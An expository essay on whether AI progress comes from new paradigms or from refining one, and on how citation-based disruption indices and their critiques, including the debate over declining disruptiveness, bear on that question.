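# Measuring whether AI progress comes from new paradigms or from exploiting one

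## What counts as a new paradigm and what counts as exploiting an old one

A research field can advance by improving an approach that already works or by adopting a different one. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have done both since the 1950s. For about thirty years, most of them wrote rules of reasoning by hand, whereas today's leading systems are large neural networks that learn from data. Recent progress has been very fast, and people disagree about whether it comes from improving one successful approach or from repeatedly finding new ones that replace the last. The answer matters for predicting how long progress might continue, because the easy improvements to any single approach may run out.

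Disruption scores and estimates of research productivity might help show whether progress comes from a new approach. Disruption scores use citations to gauge whether later researchers treat a paper as a replacement for the work it built on. Estimates of research productivity compare progress with the effort that went into it. Neither means much without an account of what counts as a new approach, and the usual one comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn.

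In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) defined paradigms as achievements that "for a time provide model problems and solutions" to a community of researchers. Physicists who accepted Newton's mechanics, for example, knew which problems were worth attempting and what a good solution looked like. Kuhn called work under a paradigm normal science and likened it to puzzle-solving, because the researcher expects that a solution exists and that familiar methods will find it. Researchers mostly ignore results that don't fit, called anomalies, or explain them away. If troublesome anomalies accumulate, the community may lose confidence in the paradigm (a crisis) and replace it with one that solves most of them (a scientific revolution). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* stresses that a revolution differs in kind from a productive period of normal science, because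 the community revises what it believed or did before and may even lose explanations it once had. Fast progress is therefore not evidence of a new paradigm, since a field can also advance quickly under an old one.

In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) drew a related distinction between two uses of effort, exploration (searching for new possibilities) and exploitation (refining existing ones). Both need the same resources, and March argued that organisations tend to favour exploitation because its returns are quicker and more certain. Success with a method also builds skill, which makes further success more likely, so a group can become so good at an inferior method that it never learns a better one. He illustrated this with a simulated organisation of 50 people who held beliefs about 30 features of the world. The people gradually adopted the organisation's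 official beliefs, while the official beliefs shifted towards those of the people who knew more. The organisation learned the most when it adapted quickly to its members and they conformed slowly, because it could learn only from people who still disagreed with it.

In a research field, exploitation is work that improves or extends the current paradigm, and exploration is work that looks for a different one. This distinction is close to Kuhn's but doesn't match it exactly, because researchers can explore for decades without causing a revolution. The incentive to exploit may be unusually strong in AI, where much of the work is judged by benchmarks, which are standard test sets for scoring competing methods. These scores are about as quick and precise as feedback gets. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue from interviews, archives and publication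 data that benchmarking discouraged exploration, though they also credit it with much of the field's pace.

### The same advance at different levels

In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn complained that readers thought he was interested only in upheavals on the scale of Copernicus or Darwin. He wrote that scientific communities exist at many levels, from all natural scientists down to small groups of specialists, and that a revolution may involve fewer than twenty-five people and seem unremarkable to everyone else. Whether an advance is a new paradigm therefore depends on the level being considered. This matters a good deal in AI, where the methods are nested. *From inference to prediction* (Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski, 2026) describes deep learning as part of machine learning, the transformer as a development within deep learning, and large language models as a product of the transformer.

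Symbolic AI, the oldest approach considered here, uses programs that reason with handwritten rules and symbols. It was a paradigm for the whole field. A well-known example is Mycin, an expert system (a program that applies rules drawn from human specialists) for diagnosing blood diseases. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) attributes the approach's decline to the difficulty of turning experts' knowledge into reliable rules, which could take years, and to the brittleness of the resulting systems as they grew. Statistical machine learning, in which an algorithm finds the rules in examples, took over from the late 1980s.

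Deep learning trains networks with many layers of adjustable connections on raw data, such as the pixels of a photograph, so nobody has to specify the useful features in advance. Its breakthrough was AlexNet, an image-recognition network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton presented in December 2012. Deep learning was a new paradigm for machine learning, since it displaced the statistical methods then in favour, but it was a refinement within the much older tradition of neural networks. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) followed more than 5,000 researchers active in leading machine learning venues in the decade before AlexNet. Those who stayed closer to their earlier topics published more, but their work drew fewer citations after the shift. This is roughly what we would expect if a revolution had devalued the old expertise.

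There was little sign of a crisis beforehand, though. According to Bao and colleagues, most machine learning researchers did not see the change coming; they knew of deep networks but thought them computationally impractical until graphics processors removed the obstacle. Kuhn's postscript allows for something like this, since it says that a crisis usually, but not necessarily, precedes a revolution, and that an instrument from another specialty can set off a crisis.

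The transformer, introduced in 2017, is a network design for sequences such as text. Its attention mechanism computes how much each word should affect the representation of every other word. At the level of the whole field, the transformer refines deep learning, but Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) make a case in *The Transformer Paradigm* for calling it a new paradigm at the level of network architecture. In a conventional network, training fixes the connection strengths, or weights, and every input passes through the same ones, whereas a transformer computes some of its effective weights from each input. Giunti and Garavaglia concede that earlier designs also computed weights from the input, so their case depends on how central the mechanism is to the transformer's normal operation and on the research community that formed around the design.

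Large-scale language-model pretraining means training a network, now almost always a transformer, to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting model can serve many purposes. OpenAI's GPT-3 is the standard early example. Judged by its architecture, pretraining exploits an existing paradigm, the transformer, but Dhar counts it as a paradigm of its own because developers had until then built a separate model for each task. On that view, the new paradigm is a new way of building AI systems.

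In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a pretrained model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. OpenAI's o1 model brought the method to wide attention in 2024. One can fairly call it a new paradigm at the level of training methods for language models. It is a refinement at every higher level, because it still uses the transformer and because reinforcement learning itself (learning by trial, error and reward) is decades old.

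Much disagreement about how many revolutions AI has had comes from this nesting. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) counts three major breakthroughs in fourteen years: AlexNet, the transformer and large language models. Koch and Peterson, whose history stops in 2021, treat everything from 2012 onwards as a single deep learning era. People who describe three revolutions may agree about every event with those who describe a monoculture, and only be counting at a different level.

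### Five things that people run together

A new paradigm is easy to confuse with novelty, disruption, impact, research productivity or growth in capability. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) quotes recent definitions of novelty as the linking of previously unconnected ideas and disruption as the replacement of established ideas with new ones. Impact is how much later work draws on a result, which researchers usually gauge by counting citations. Research productivity is a technology's growth rate divided by the research effort spent on it. To estimate how research productivity changes, economists use an idea production function, an equation that relates growth to effort and to the level the technology has already reached. Growth in capability is how much better the systems become, regardless of the resources used.

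Deep learning shows that AI systems can become much more capable without comparably new ideas. Koch and Peterson argue that it took over because it was uniquely able to benefit from large datasets and faster computing, not because of any major intellectual advance. This may understate the engineering achievements of 2012, but the basic method was old by then, and image recognition improved far more than the ideas behind it had changed. The case also shows that an old idea can become a new paradigm when a research community adopts it as its shared approach, as happened after 2012.

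### References and citations

Every research paper ends with a list of references, the earlier works its authors chose to acknowledge. If a 2015 paper lists the AlexNet paper among its references, the AlexNet paper gains a forward citation. Citation databases, such as the widely used OpenAlex and Web of Science, index publications and record these links, so a program can find both what a paper cites and which later papers cite it. Their records contain errors. Méndez Isla and colleagues, who drew 4.9 million publications from OpenAlex, warn that its figures for 2002 reflect re-indexing and a backlog of conference proceedings from the 1990s.

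Kuhn suggested in his preface that a shift in the literature researchers cite might indicate a revolution. Citations do seem to reflect the division between schools at the broadest level. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) took the 100 authors cited most by publications mentioning "artificial intelligence" and linked those whom the publications tended to cite together. An algorithm that looks for groups in networks split them into two cohesive clusters, which fits the article's history of a long rivalry between symbolic and neural-network researchers.

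Disruption scores apply similar reasoning to single papers. The best known, the CD index, rates a paper as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without citing its references, and as consolidating if they tend to cite both. The idea is that researchers who cite only the newer paper no longer need the work it built on. This assumes that citations track intellectual debts, and Larrègue and Gingras object that there is no accepted theory of why researchers cite what they cite. Authors also cite to persuade, or to use a famous name as shorthand for an idea.

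### Two hypotheses and what each would lead one to expect

The rival claims need a stated period and a stated level.

- The exploitation hypothesis: over the period, most of the field's progress comes from work that improves or extends one paradigm at that level, and no other paradigm replaces it.
- The succession hypothesis: over the period, most of the field's progress comes from new paradigms at that level, each of which replaces the last as the community's shared approach.

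Running the same methods with more data and computing power counts as exploitation. The two hypotheses do not cover every case, since a field might stall or rival paradigms might coexist, though Kuhn thought the latter rare. Both hypotheses can be true of AI over the same years, as long as they concern different levels.

| What one measures | If the field exploits one paradigm | If it keeps producing new ones | Expected either way |
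|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | New papers draw citations together with the same founding works, year after year | Occasionally a paper draws citations without its predecessors, and the older literature drops out of reference lists | Most papers are consolidating |
| Spread of attention | Researchers gather around one approach and stay there | Attention spreads over rivals, then gathers around a new centre | Crowding after a breakthrough |
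| Progress per unit of effort | Falls as easy improvements run out, without lasting recovery | Falls within each paradigm and recovers when a new one arrives | A fall between one paradigm and the next |
| Size of innovations | Many small gains that add up | A few very large gains that make up much of the total | Many small gains |

No measure of anything in the last column can separate the hypotheses. Growth in capability belongs there too, because either process can produce it. The entry on consolidating papers is a problem for average disruption scores, because most papers are normal science even in a field with frequent revolutions, and a handful of founding papers will hardly move the mean. Crowding has the same weakness. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a follower of Kuhn could read convergence on one approach as ordinary normal science. They answer that what matters is how much variety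 the winning paradigm leaves for its successor, which is close to the lesson of March's simulation. But that variety bears on whether the next paradigm will come, and crowding today cannot show whether the last few gains came from new paradigms.

The middle columns list tendencies, and some are weaker than they look. Progress per unit of effort might rise for a while under pure exploitation because, as March observed, people get better at what they practise. A better training recipe can produce large gains within a paradigm, and a new paradigm can perform badly at first, as neural networks did for decades. The size of an innovation is therefore poor evidence of whether it is a new paradigm, unless one also knows what it replaced.

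A paradigm can also outlast the period being measured. Koch and Peterson date the symbolic era from 1955 to 1987. An observer who measured any ten years in the middle of it would have correctly found a field exploiting one paradigm, but would have been wrong to expect the same of the next thirty years. The years since AlexNet make up less than half of such an era, so even clear evidence of exploitation since 2012 would be weak evidence of how often the whole field changes paradigms. Architectures and training methods have changed faster, so the same years include several chances to see one approach replace another at those levels.

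## The disruption index and what it measures

Funk and Owen-Smith proposed the CD index for patents in 2017 because they thought a citation count could show how widely people used a technology but not whether it strengthened or undermined earlier technologies (Leibel and Bornmann, 2023, *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics*). Wu, Wang and Evans applied the index to scientific papers in 2019. Much of the literature calls it the disruption index, or D.

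To score a focal paper, a program finds every later paper that cites the focal paper, its references or both, and sorts them into three groups:

- nI is the number of later papers that cite the focal paper and none of its references.
- nJ is the number that cite the focal paper and at least one of its references.
- nK is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the focal paper.

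The score is

CD = (nI − nJ) / (nI + nJ + nK)

The focal paper scores 1 if all of these later papers cite it without its references, and −1 if all of them cite it together with at least one of its references. Suppose 10 later papers cite only the focal paper, 5 cite it with its references, and 5 cite only the references. The score is (10 − 5) / 20, or 0.25. Now suppose one of the references is famous, so 500 papers rather than 5 cite only the references. The score falls to 5 / 515, or about 0.01, even though citations to the focal paper haven't changed.

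The index includes nK because, if a paper had really replaced its predecessors, few people would go on citing the predecessors alone. But Leibel and Bornmann point out that nK has the intended effect only when nI is larger than nJ. A large nK pulls every score towards zero, including negative ones. If nI and nJ are swapped in the example, the paper scores −0.25 when nK is 5 and −0.01 when nK is 500, so it looks less consolidating the more people cite its references without citing it.

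Two Nobel-winning papers are the usual examples. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the double helix scores 0.62, based on citations from its first five years. It superseded rival models of DNA, such as Pauling's triple helix, so later biologists had little reason to cite them. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper used established theorems to develop a method for calculating the structure of electrons. It scores −0.22 because people who used the method kept citing the earlier work. Both papers drew more than a hundred citations in their first five years, so a citation count alone would hardly distinguish them.

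### Why most scores are close to zero

A little algebra shows how much of a score comes from the focal paper and how much from the company it keeps. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited* Reference, rewrite the formula as

CD = d / (1 + R), where d = (nI − nJ) / (nI + nJ) and R = nK / (nI + nJ)

The term d depends only on what share of the papers citing the focal paper also cite its references. R is the ratio of papers that cite only those references to papers that cite the focal paper. In the worked example, d stays at one third while R rises from one third to 33.

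Lin and colleagues then simplify R to a comparison with only the most-cited reference, because some of a paper's references are far more famous than others. In a random sample of 1,000 papers, the most-cited reference accounted for about 40 per cent of all citations to the list. The simplification is rough, because the whole list draws about 2.5 times as many citations as its top entry and the final formula omits this factor. For a paper with a d of 0.5 and as many citations as its top reference, the formula gives a score of 0.25, but including the factor would give 0.14. The true value should usually lie between the two, because nK counts a later paper once however many of the references it cites.

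Among 22 million papers with at least ten citations each, the median paper's most-cited reference had 119 times as many citations as the paper itself, and only about 1 per cent of papers were cited more than their most-cited reference. Lin and colleagues put the median CD score at about −0.0001. They consider this low median a strength, because a high score then identifies the rare paper that both replaces a well-known work and receives more citations than it. It also means that in a field with a few enormously cited works, such as machine learning, a paper that cites them will score near zero almost regardless of its content.

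At the other extreme, a paper can score high on almost no evidence. Larrègue and Gingras describe a paper with three citations, two of them from papers that don't cite its references. If no other papers cite those references, it scores 0.33, higher than many famous discoveries. Funk and Owen-Smith anticipated this problem and proposed a second version that weights the score by how much people used the invention, but few researchers have adopted it.

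### Variants of the index

The 5 in the variants' names has two meanings. CD5 is the CD index computed from citations in the five years after publication. DI5 has no time limit, but it counts a later paper in nJ only if that paper cites at least five of the focal paper's references. *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index* (Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues, 2026) explains that this threshold filters out later papers that share only a few highly cited references with the focal paper. DI5nok uses the same threshold and also drops nK.

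These choices can affect a paper's score more than anything about the paper itself. In the worked example, nI is 10, nJ is 5 and nK is 500. Suppose only one of the five papers in nJ cites at least five of the original paper's references.

| Index | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CD | (10 − 5) / (10 + 5 + 500) | 0.01 |
| DI5 | (10 − 1) / (10 + 1 + 500) | 0.02 |
| DI5nok | (10 − 1) / (10 + 1) | 0.82 |

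The length of the citation window also affects the score. Lin and colleagues argue against a five-year window because scores may take ten years or more to settle and disruptive papers tend to be recognised slowly. Watson and Crick's paper scores 0.96 on a long window. The choice of window can even reverse a finding. With five years, larger teams appear to write more disruptive papers once other factors are controlled for, but with ten years or more they appear to write less disruptive ones. Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, compared the scores of about six million papers five and ten years after publication and found that the later CD score was higher more than 60 per cent of the time. Long windows are hard to use in a field as young as modern AI, where the transformer paper is only nine years old.

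Other variants replace the single scale with separate scores for disruption and consolidation. The CD index treats the two as opposites, so a paper with 500 citers in nI and 500 in nJ scores zero, the same as a paper with one of each. But the first paper may have founded a new line of work for one community while extending an old line for another, and separate scores preserve that information. *Evaluation and Comparison of the Academic Quality of Open-Access Mega Journals* describes one such "absolute" index, which uses only the papers that cite the focal paper alone.

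Within-year percentiles use the same formula but rank each paper against others from the same year. This removes any general drift in scores, whether it comes from science or from citation habits. As a result, percentiles can identify the most disruptive papers of 1990 and of 2020 but cannot show which year's papers were more disruptive overall.

### Disruptive papers that lose their own place

A paper may displace its predecessors but soon lose its place to a successor. *The critical role of persistent disruption in advancing science* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure to detect this. The measure scores each citation link separately by applying the CD formula to a paper and one reference at a time. If 60 later papers cite the paper but not the reference, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the reference, the link scores (60 − 20) / 100, or 0.4.

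*China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (Deng, Ma and Liu, 2026) combines the scores of individual citation links into two measures for each paper. Reference disruption is the average score of the links to the paper's references, and measures how far the paper displaced the work it built on. Citation disruption is the average score of the links from papers that cite it, and measures how far those papers displaced it. A persistently disruptive paper has high reference disruption and low citation disruption.

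In the 2025 study, papers that displaced earlier ones were often displaced themselves later. Those that were not displaced were more likely to win awards and received more citations. Recent papers were less disruptive on average than older ones, but those that did displace their predecessors were more likely to last.

This distinction bears more directly on the question about AI than a plain CD score does. A founding paper should displace older work and soon be displaced itself if the field's paradigms replace one another quickly, but it should be persistently disruptive if the field settles on one paradigm. The CD index could give founding papers in both cases the same high score.

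Reference disruption, an average also called 1D, has a serious weakness, though. Zhou and colleagues found that it rates review articles, which summarise existing research, as more disruptive on average than original studies. It also rises with the length of the reference list. Lin, Yang and Wu plausibly attribute this to the average giving an obscure reference as much weight as a landmark. A paper that cites thirty forgotten papers can easily draw more attention than most of them, even if it only extends the one important work it cites.

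### Comparisons with experts and prizes

The most favourable evidence for the CD index comes from a survey. In 2019 Wu, Wang and Evans asked scholars in several disciplines to name papers that had disrupted their fields and papers that had consolidated them. Lin and colleagues report that 20 scholars gave 190 responses. The papers named as disruptive averaged 0.21 on the index, in the top 1 per cent of all papers, and those named as consolidating averaged −0.011, in the bottom 13 per cent. A paper picked at random from the disruptive set scores higher than one picked at random from the consolidating set about 83 per cent of the time.

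That is good agreement, but the sample was small, and the interviewers supplied definitions and examples of each kind. The scholars also chose the papers themselves, presumably picking clear cases. An index could separate those well and still be unreliable for the ordinary papers that make up most of any average.

Milestones and prizes provide larger samples. Gebhart and Funk (2023), in *A Mathematical Framework for Citation Disruption*, found that the CD index, which Funk co-invented, ranked Nobel-winning papers only slightly above the median paper after five and ten years, with a wide spread. Ranking by citation count put them in the top 10 per cent on average. Measures that followed chains of citations over many steps also did better than the CD index.

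Zhou and colleagues ran the broadest test, on 10.7 million papers from 1990 to 2020. They calculated how often an honoured paper outscored another paper chosen at random, so 50 per cent would be no better than chance.

| Honoured papers | CD | DI5 | DI5nok | Citation count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (35 papers) | 63% | 75% | 63% | 83% |
| Nobel Prize (63) | 53% | 87% | 50% | 99.9% |
| Lasker Awards (196) | 31% | 75% | 39% | 97% |
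| Physical Review milestones (51) | 62% | 89% | 58% | 99% |
| *Science* breakthroughs of the year (247) | 25% | 80% | 41% | 99% |

The CD index ranked Lasker papers, which report medical advances, and *Science* breakthroughs well below the typical paper, probably because of how the index is calculated. Most papers score just below zero because far fewer papers cite them than cite their references. A heavily cited paper scores further from zero, and that score is negative if the papers citing it also cite its references.

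DI5 did much better, but DI5nok, which has the same threshold, did not. Only DI5 includes nK, which makes the score depend on how well known the focal paper is relative to its references. DI5 may therefore have done well more because it resembles a citation count than because it detects disruption. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether combining each index with citation counts improved on citation counts alone. The CD index added at least 1 per cent only for the Turing Award papers, and DI5nok added the most there, raising the figure from 83 to 89 per cent. These papers come from computer science, which is encouraging for studies of AI, but there were only 35 of them.

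The failures support only limited conclusions, because prize committees reward important work, which need not be disruptive. Kohn and Sham's paper was important because it made existing theory usable. Zhou and colleagues call prizes an expedient stand-in for disruption. But defenders of disruption scores have often cited prize papers as support, so they cannot count the high-scoring ones as confirmation and dismiss the rest as important but consolidating.

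### When two teams make the same discovery

A plainer fault of the disruption index is that it can misjudge simultaneous discoveries. On 11 November 1974, two teams of physicists announced the same new particle, which challenged the accepted three-quark model. Their papers appeared in the same issue of *Physical Review Letters* and cited each other. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Machine learning rewrites the rules for measuring scientific disruption*, reports that this mutual citation moved their scores from the top 1 to 4 per cent of papers to the bottom 1 per cent.

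Suppose that 100 later papers cite both discoveries and nothing older. If neither team cites the other, all 100 belong to nI and each discovery scores 1, the most disruptive score possible. If each team adds one reference, to the other's paper, the same 100 papers move into nJ because they now cite the focal paper and one of its references. Each discovery then scores −1, the most consolidating score possible.

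Leaving the rival paper out of the count doesn't help. In *How Hard Is It to Impact the Impact of Your Paper*, Yang (2026) defines the index so that two papers citing each other do not count as each other's citers. That removes one paper from the sum but doesn't change how the 100 are counted. Yang also notes that computer scientists often publish a conference paper and then a journal version that cites it. Unless the database merges the two versions, papers that cite both will make the journal version look consolidating in the same way.

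Kim, Kojaku and Ahn give another case in *Measuring Disruption and Simultaneous Discoveries*. In 1964 Englert and Brout, and a few weeks later Higgs, independently proposed the mechanism that gives elementary particles mass. Englert and Brout's paper scores 0.15, in the top 3 per cent, and Higgs's scores −0.27, in the bottom 0.1 per cent. Kim and colleagues also examined 57 papers that the American Physical Society had named as milestones but fell in the bottom tenth of CD scores. They traced 25 of the low scores to simultaneous discoveries or to teams that had spread one piece of work over several papers, which leaves 32 unexplained.

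Kohn and Sham's paper is on their list of simultaneous discoveries, paired with a 1964 paper by Hohenberg and Kohn. The label is debatable because Kohn co-wrote both papers and the second built on the first, so they look more like one discovery published in two parts. Either way, the score of this standard example of a consolidating paper may partly reflect how the work was divided between the two papers.

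### The embedding disruptiveness measure

Kim and colleagues published an alternative, the embedding disruptiveness measure, in *Science Advances* in 2026. It uses the whole citation network instead of a paper's immediate neighbours. A program takes random walks along citations from paper to paper and learns two vectors (lists of numbers that can be read as directions in space) for each paper. The past vector represents the research a paper builds on, and the future vector represents the research that follows from it.

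When a walk moves forward in time, the program adjusts the starting paper's future vector to better predict the past vectors of the papers the walk reaches. When a walk moves backward, it adjusts the past vector to better predict the future vectors of earlier papers. After training, a paper's future vector points roughly in the average direction of its descendants' past vectors, so it summarises what later researchers built on. The paper's two vectors point the same way if those researchers built on the same work as the paper did, and diverge if they did not build on that work. The score is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which runs from 0 (the same direction) to 2 (opposite directions).

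A single citation between rival teams has little effect on this measure, because the two discoveries still lead to much the same later research. The measure put the two 1974 papers in the top 5 to 7 per cent and gave both 1964 papers a score of 0.96. Since simultaneous discoveries should have similar future vectors, Kim and colleagues also searched 55 million papers for the pairs whose future vectors were closest. They found 18,417 candidate pairs and confirmed 64 of the 80 highly cited ones they checked by hand.

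Rock-Torcivia reports three limitations of the measure: it would need compute-intensive retraining to track change over time, it leaves out papers with very few citations, and it cannot match discoveries made in communities that never cite each other. The scores also depend on the training settings, so Kim and colleagues advise users to compare ranks. The measure is harder to interpret than nJ, which can be traced to a list of papers, because it is hard to explain why two vectors in a hundred dimensions are far apart.

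There is also some doubt about what the embedding measure detects. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, compared it with the CD index on 36,113 submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. The embedding measure could score 62 per cent of the papers and the CD index 35 per cent. Most CD scores were close to 0 or 1 because Huang's network contained only citations within the conference. A paper from the most-cited 2 per cent outranked another paper 83 per cent of the time on the embedding measure and 60 per cent of the time on the CD index.

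That shows the embedding measure tracks popularity. When Huang used a language model to judge which papers were disruptive from their titles and abstracts, the embedding measure did no better than chance at identifying them. This comparison is weak, since the language model picked out only nine papers and two runs of it often disagreed. The embedding measure also gave low ranks to some celebrated papers that extended a recent line of work, such as one on generating images by gradually removing noise, which ranked at the 26th percentile. These low ranks may be right, since a celebrated paper can be an excellent exploitation of an existing paradigm, though Huang treats them as a blind spot.

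### Replacing references and replacing paradigms

Even a better formula would leave open what it means for a paper to displace earlier work. Researchers often connect the CD index to Kuhn, treating high scores as signs of a revolution and low ones as normal science. *Rethinking scientific progress in the social sciences* (Newig, Rose and colleagues) objects that later papers can cite a paper instead of its references even when it has made nothing in them obsolete. The paper may have presented an old idea as new, or it may come from a community that has stopped reading work from neighbouring ones. Fields with little agreement on fundamentals would then look especially disruptive, although on Kuhn's account they have no paradigm to overthrow.

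Newig and colleagues also argue that most breakthroughs are cumulative. They cite one study of 761 major discoveries, virtually all of which built on existing knowledge, and another of 335 breakthrough articles, most of which counted as normal science. If that is right, a field could produce breakthroughs every year and still have consistently low disruption scores.

Larrègue and Gingras interpret the index as a record of changes in bibliographies. In the data behind a 2026 article in *Science*, they found that Iraq and Nigeria had the largest shares of papers scoring above zero, at 57.5 and 56 per cent, compared with 26.9 per cent for China. They suggest that researchers in small or poorly funded systems may be replacing internationally shared references with local ones. The data cannot confirm this explanation, but it is far more plausible than the idea that Iraq's research is the most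 revolutionary in the world.

Defenders of the index have responded to criticism by narrowing what they claim it measures. Lin and colleagues now say it measures relative innovation, meaning how far a paper displaces its most-cited reference as an answer to the same question, as light bulbs replaced candles. They suggest "Displacement Index" might be a more accurate name. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) uses this reading to distinguish disruptive papers, which replace a dominant idea within a topic, from novel papers, which combine unusual sources and carry a dominant idea into distant topics.

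Lin and colleagues' evidence comes from 49,077 papers with more than 100 citations and disruption scores above 0.2. Of these, 52 per cent shared a field with their most-cited reference, against an expected 1.4 per cent if fields were matched at random. But random matching is a poor baseline, because most authors cite mainly their own field. It would be more useful to compare these papers with consolidating papers, which might share a field with their most-cited references just as often.

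Their own examples also show that the index counts both a refutation and a fruitful new starting point as "displacing" earlier work. Watson and Crick's model replaced Pauling and Corey's, which was wrong. Turing's 1937 paper on computability scores 0.71, and its most-cited reference is Gödel's paper on the incompleteness theorems. Turing gave later researchers a new framework, and many of them cited him without citing Gödel, but Gödel's theorems remained true and central to logic. Researchers may also stop citing a work because they have absorbed it so completely that it no longer seems to need a reference.

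Bornmann and colleagues say that earlier studies assumed a link between high scores and revolutionary discoveries rather than adequately testing it, and they plan to ask immunologists directly. They published the design in October 2026, before collecting answers. Respondents will read an account of a revolution in chemistry, name a revolutionary discovery in immunology and the papers behind it, and rate how well the discovery fits features of Kuhn's theory, such as the resolution of a crisis. The team will then compare the scores of those papers with scores across the field. It has addresses for about 18,000 researchers and expects roughly 3 per cent to reply, which would be some 500 people, compared with 20 in the earlier survey.

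The defenders' narrower reading is sound, but it makes each score evidence of change at only one level. If later papers cited the paper introducing a new network design but not its predecessor's, the high score would be evidence that one architecture had replaced another, but not that the wider field had changed its paradigm.

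## Whether the measured decline in disruption is real

The CD index became widely known in 2023, when Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used it to report in *Nature* that papers and patents had been getting less disruptive for decades. If they are right, research of almost every kind has been shifting towards exploitation, and low scores in AI would be part of that general pattern. But if the decline comes from how databases record citations, falling scores in AI could have the same cause.

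Park, Leahey and Funk calculated CD5 for about 25 million papers in Web of Science from 1945 to 2010, and for 3.9 million US patents from 1976 to 2010. The average score for papers fell by more than 90 per cent in every field. It went from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. For patents, the fall between 1980 and 2010 ranged from 79 per cent in computers and communications (0.30 to 0.06) to 92 per cent in drugs and medicine (0.38 to 0.03). The steepest drops came early, and patent scores began to level off between 2000 and 2005.

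Park, Leahey and Funk found the same decline in four other collections of papers, among Nobel-winning papers and in leading journals. The language of titles changed too, with verbs such as "produce" and "form" giving way to "improve" and "enhance". They attributed the decline partly to researchers drawing on a narrower range of earlier work. They doubted that the easy discoveries had run out, because that would probably have happened at different times in different fields, whereas the scores fell everywhere. But a fault in the measure would also produce a similar decline across fields.

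They also found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant while the total grew enormously, which complicates the pessimistic reading. Suppose a field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000, with ten highly disruptive papers each year throughout. The disruptive share falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the average score falls with it, but the field still gets as many new starts each year. The succession hypothesis concerns how often new paradigms arrive, so the count is more relevant to it than the average.

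### Records without references

A zero-reference record is a database entry that lists no references, whether or not the document has any. No later paper can be counted as citing the record's references, so nJ and nK in the CD index are both zero and the formula reduces to nI / nI. A single citation is therefore enough for a score of 1, the highest possible. With no citations, the score is undefined.

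A change in the share of records without references, which score 1, can produce a large decline by itself. Suppose that papers with recorded references average 0.02 in every year. If 30 per cent of the scored records from 1945 have no references, the average for that year is about 0.31. If only 2 per cent of those from 2010 have none, the average is about 0.04. The overall average falls by almost 90 per cent, although the average for papers with recorded references hasn't changed.

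Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that dataset artefacts largely explain the measured decline. They found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents in the 2023 study with a disruption score of exactly 1. A bug in plotting software had left these works out of the study's histograms, but they still counted towards its averages. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

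Holst and colleagues used SciSciNet, an open database, for much of their analysis because Web of Science requires a licence. Of the 39.9 million papers they took from it, nearly 8.9 million had a disruption score of 1, and 97 per cent of those had no recorded references. They drew random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents from the zero-reference records that scored 1 and looked up the original documents. They found references in 93 per cent of the papers and 98 per cent of the patents. They attribute the measured decline in disruption to better record-keeping since 1945.

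The 2023 study did control for the number of references, using a regression (a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant). But the regression treated each additional reference as having the same effect on the score, which misses the jump in scores at zero references. Holst and colleagues added a variable for whether a record had any references. In the SciSciNet data, this raised the share of variation in scores explained by the model from 15 per cent to 95 per cent.

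*Nature* published the critique on 12 August 2026, almost three years after the team submitted it. VUB, the Brussels university where most of the team works, gives the final title as "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption", which is much milder than the preprint's title. Vincent Ginis, who led the research, cautioned that the correction does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

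The original team's reply appeared in *Nature* the same day. In a preprint of the reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) respond to the complaint about data quality by questioning the critics' own data. They matched most of the SciSciNet sample to another database and found that a fifth of the matched works were not research. There were at least 2.8 million editorials, obituaries, corrections and similar items, along with 1.5 million books and proceedings. A title search found 456 *For Dummies* guides and *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*. Works of these kinds do not list references. Their share of the sample fell from 40 per cent in 1945 to 8 per cent in 2010, which could explain the falling share of zero-reference records even if the database made no errors.

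The hand check has a similar problem. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues looked up, 48 were also in Web of Science. It had the references for 45 of those, and the 2023 study had excluded the other three. The references missing from SciSciNet are therefore weak evidence of gaps in the records behind the original result.

Park and colleagues' check does not settle the question for the 972,161 high-scoring papers in Web of Science itself. They began with papers whose references were missing from SciSciNet, so they could not determine how many of Web of Science's own zero-reference records are errors. The critics' test on this database is also imperfect. They lacked the information to identify papers without references, so they removed every paper with a score of 1, including any whose score was correct. If the most disruptive papers really had become rarer, removing them would hide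 the decline.

Regression gives a better test. When Park and colleagues ran the critics' own model on the original data, the predicted score still fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010 and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. They also note that the critics' published regression showed a statistically significant decline, which the critics did not discuss. This is a good point, but the size of the decline matters more than its significance, because almost any trend will be statistically significant with more than twenty million papers.

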